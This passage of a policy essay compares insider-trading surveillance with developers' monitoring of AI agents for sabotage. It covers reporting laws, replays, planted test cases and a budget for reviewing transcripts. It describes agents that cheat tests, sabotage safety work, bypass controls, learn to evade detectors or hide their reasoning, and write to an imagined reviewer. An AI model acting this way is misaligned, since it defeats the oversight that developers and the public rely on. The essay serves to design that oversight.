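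The laws are too new for a final verdict. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's SB 53 as a first step meant to generate evidence for later policies, and say the state still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

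The Institute for Law & AI wants California to require reports of observable events, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. It also wants the state to be able to investigate incidents and send confidential alerts to other developers. On November 18, the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and mandatory independent oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override the three states' reporting rules with a federal version, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post.

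A report that could help train or test a detector would have to include the relevant parts of the transcript, how the developer found the case, and the evidence about intent. Publishing these details could show future models what detectors look for, so it would be safer for developers and regulators to share them confidentially with each other.

Reporting duties can also give a company a reason not to look for incidents, since it can't report what it doesn't find. Bank regulators addressed this by fining JPMorgan Chase for inadequate monitoring. The Institute for Law & AI similarly recommends a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting AI incidents.

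### What does not carry over

The threat of prison or a fine deters traders, but there is no good reason to think it deters AI agents. Penalties can still influence developers, though the civil penalties KPMG lists under California's law, up to $1 million per violation, are small for a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI.

Regulators can follow suspicious trading profits to a named account. Agents that cheat to pass a test may leave a similar trace in the form of unexpected success. If agents suddenly solve tasks that no earlier model could solve, as with the 198 unsolved tasks at OpenAI, someone should check how they did it. This check won't reveal an agent that damages its work without improving its own score.

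Courts supply labels that a defendant had a chance to dispute, whereas often nobody argues the other side when a developer decides whether its own model acted deliberately. Legal cases over AI incidents may eventually provide some findings that have been contested in court. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack, and the Institute for Law & AI sees a plausible case for applying the federal computer-hacking law to such incidents. But courts would first have to resolve hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility, and they might rule on whether the company was reckless without deciding what the agent knew.

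Traders are also separate people with different habits. Patel and Putniņš estimated that the authorities have roughly a 14 percent chance of catching any one insider trader. At that rate, if 100 traders act independently, the chance that all of them escape is less than one in three million. If 100 copies of a model look identical to a detector that has a 14 percent chance of recognizing their behavior, the chance that all of them escape is 86 percent. Real copies vary somewhat, so the actual chance is between these figures, but adding copies raises the chance of catching at least one much less than adding people does.

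Finally, training can change the behavior a detector was built to recognize. Traders also learn from published cases, as Fei Yan apparently tried to do, but a model in training may receive thousands of rewards and penalties in a short time. If a developer penalizes everything a detector flags, the number of alerts may fall because the model has stopped misbehaving or because it has learned to misbehave in ways the detector doesn't flag.

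Anthropic modified the classifier that watches its training environments so that models would have no incentive to evade it. It had earlier undone three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Because models may learn to evade a detector used in training, a developer should keep at least one detector entirely out of training and use it only for measurement.

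### What developers can do that regulators can't

The clearest advantage of AI oversight is that developers can re-run an agent from a chosen point with altered evidence. They can also replay past failures to test new safeguards. When OpenAI did this with a small set of cases, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. However, a replay may not repeat the original act, because the model's choices are partly random and the developer can't reconstruct the environment perfectly. An agent that behaves well in a replay may still have acted deliberately the first time. Developers also can't re-run an agent unless they have kept the old model and a copy of its environment.

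A developer can plant an opportunity for sabotage in an agent's work, or slip a known case into the reviewers' queue, whereas FINRA can't announce a fake merger to see who trades ahead of it. OpenAI turned failures it had observed into tests, and reports that improving the model's results on them made it behave more safely in actual use. But such tests cover only misbehavior that someone has already seen. An agent may also behave differently if it suspects a test. If agents learn that some opportunities are planted, they may treat real ones as fake, a belief that Mythos 5 showed can be harmful.

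An agent's written reasoning can be evidence of its intent, much like a trader's private notes, provided that training hasn't taught the agent to write for an audience. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalize models for their written reasoning, because this could teach them to hide their reasoning. But it found that some training runs had done so by accident, and traced the problem to several configuration errors. A developer that relies on this evidence needs to know whether the model's reasoning was rewarded or penalized in training.

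### Is the analogy sound?

The argument for transferring these practices is that regulators have solved cases without a good classifier. They can't tell from a single trade what the buyer knew, but they solved the Loudon case by starting from an announcement, searching the trades made before it, and asking questions that led to a confession. Each step has an equivalent for AI agents, and some are easier. A developer can search its own records without a subpoena and question an agent thousands of times. FINRA's machine-learning models also came after decades of investigations had produced cases to learn from. On this view, the shortage of confirmed sabotage is a reason to adopt the investigative procedures first, because they produce confirmed cases.

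The opposing argument is that these procedures work only because of conditions in financial markets. A takeover announcement has a date and names a company, and a profitable trade puts money in an account. Sabotage of safety research may leave no comparable evidence. Even with such evidence, the authorities probably miss most insider trading. Markets can still function because most insider trades do limited damage and the fear of prosecution deters others, but a developer that misses one corrupted safety test might release a dangerous model as a result. Surveillance that looks thorough could even make matters worse by giving the developer false confidence. The Boston Stock Exchange had a surveillance system throughout the years when it missed hundreds of violations a day.

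The second argument is convincing about how much sabotage a copied system would catch, so developers shouldn't treat a lack of alerts as proof of safety. It is a much weaker reason to reject the procedures. Any other detection method would also need complete records and reviewers who don't dismiss correct flags, and recalculating safety results would reduce the damage from a corrupted test even if nobody learned why it was wrong.

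### Dividing a fixed review budget

Suppose a developer has four reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on transcripts, 120 hours in total. A quick check takes ten minutes, and a thorough investigation takes five hours of staff time. As before, agents produce ten million transcripts a week, ten of which contain sabotage, and the detector raises nine true alerts and about 100,000 false ones. The developer might start by dividing the reviewers' hours as follows.

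| Activity | Hours a week | Work done |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked alerts | 60 | 240 quick checks and 4 investigations |
| Checks on the reviewers | 10 | 40 closed alerts reread and 20 planted cases |
| Random audit | 20 | 120 quick checks |
| Look-backs after a harmful event | 30 | Depends on the event |

The value of the first row depends almost entirely on how well the detector ranks its alerts. If the nine true alerts are randomly distributed through the list, 240 checks a week will find about one act of sabotage a year. Spending all 120 hours on quick checks of alerts would raise that to only about three a year. But if three of the nine usually rank among the top 240, reviewers will see about 150 a year. The developer can get some idea of which is closer to the truth by running planted cases through the detector and counting how many reach the top 240, though real cases may be harder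 to detect.

In a 50-week year, the reviewers would read 12,000 alerts and close about 11,800 without an investigation. Suppose second readers recheck 2,000 of the closed alerts and find ten that deserved an investigation. Scaled up to all 11,800, that gives an estimate of about 59 wrongly closed alerts, with a plausible range of 28 to 108. If the estimate is high, the reviewers should read fewer alerts more carefully.

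The random audit would cover 6,000 transcripts a year and would almost certainly find no sabotage, but it can still measure how often the detector misses milder misbehavior. If agents evade restrictions in 1 percent of runs, the audit will find about 60 examples. If the detector flagged 45 of those, its estimated miss rate is 25 percent, with a plausible range of 15 to 38 percent. No other row of the table measures what the detector misses in ordinary work, so the developer should keep the audit even when the alerts seem more urgent.

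Now suppose a recalculated safety test gives a worse result than the one on record. Investigators collect the 3,000 transcripts in which the same model edited scoring scripts, and six of these contain sabotage. The same detector would flag five of the six, along with about 30 transcripts without sabotage. Reviewers could check all 35 alerts in about six hours and use the remaining 24 hours for four thorough investigations. About one alert in seven would be real, compared with one in 11,000 in the full set.

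The false-positive rate may be higher in this group because every transcript in it involves changes to a scoring script. A 10 percent rate would produce about 300 false alerts, and the quick checks would take 51 hours instead of six, which is still less than two weeks of the 30-hour weekly look-back budget. In weeks without a harmful event, the reviewers could use those 30 hours to recalculate more safety results to find the next event.
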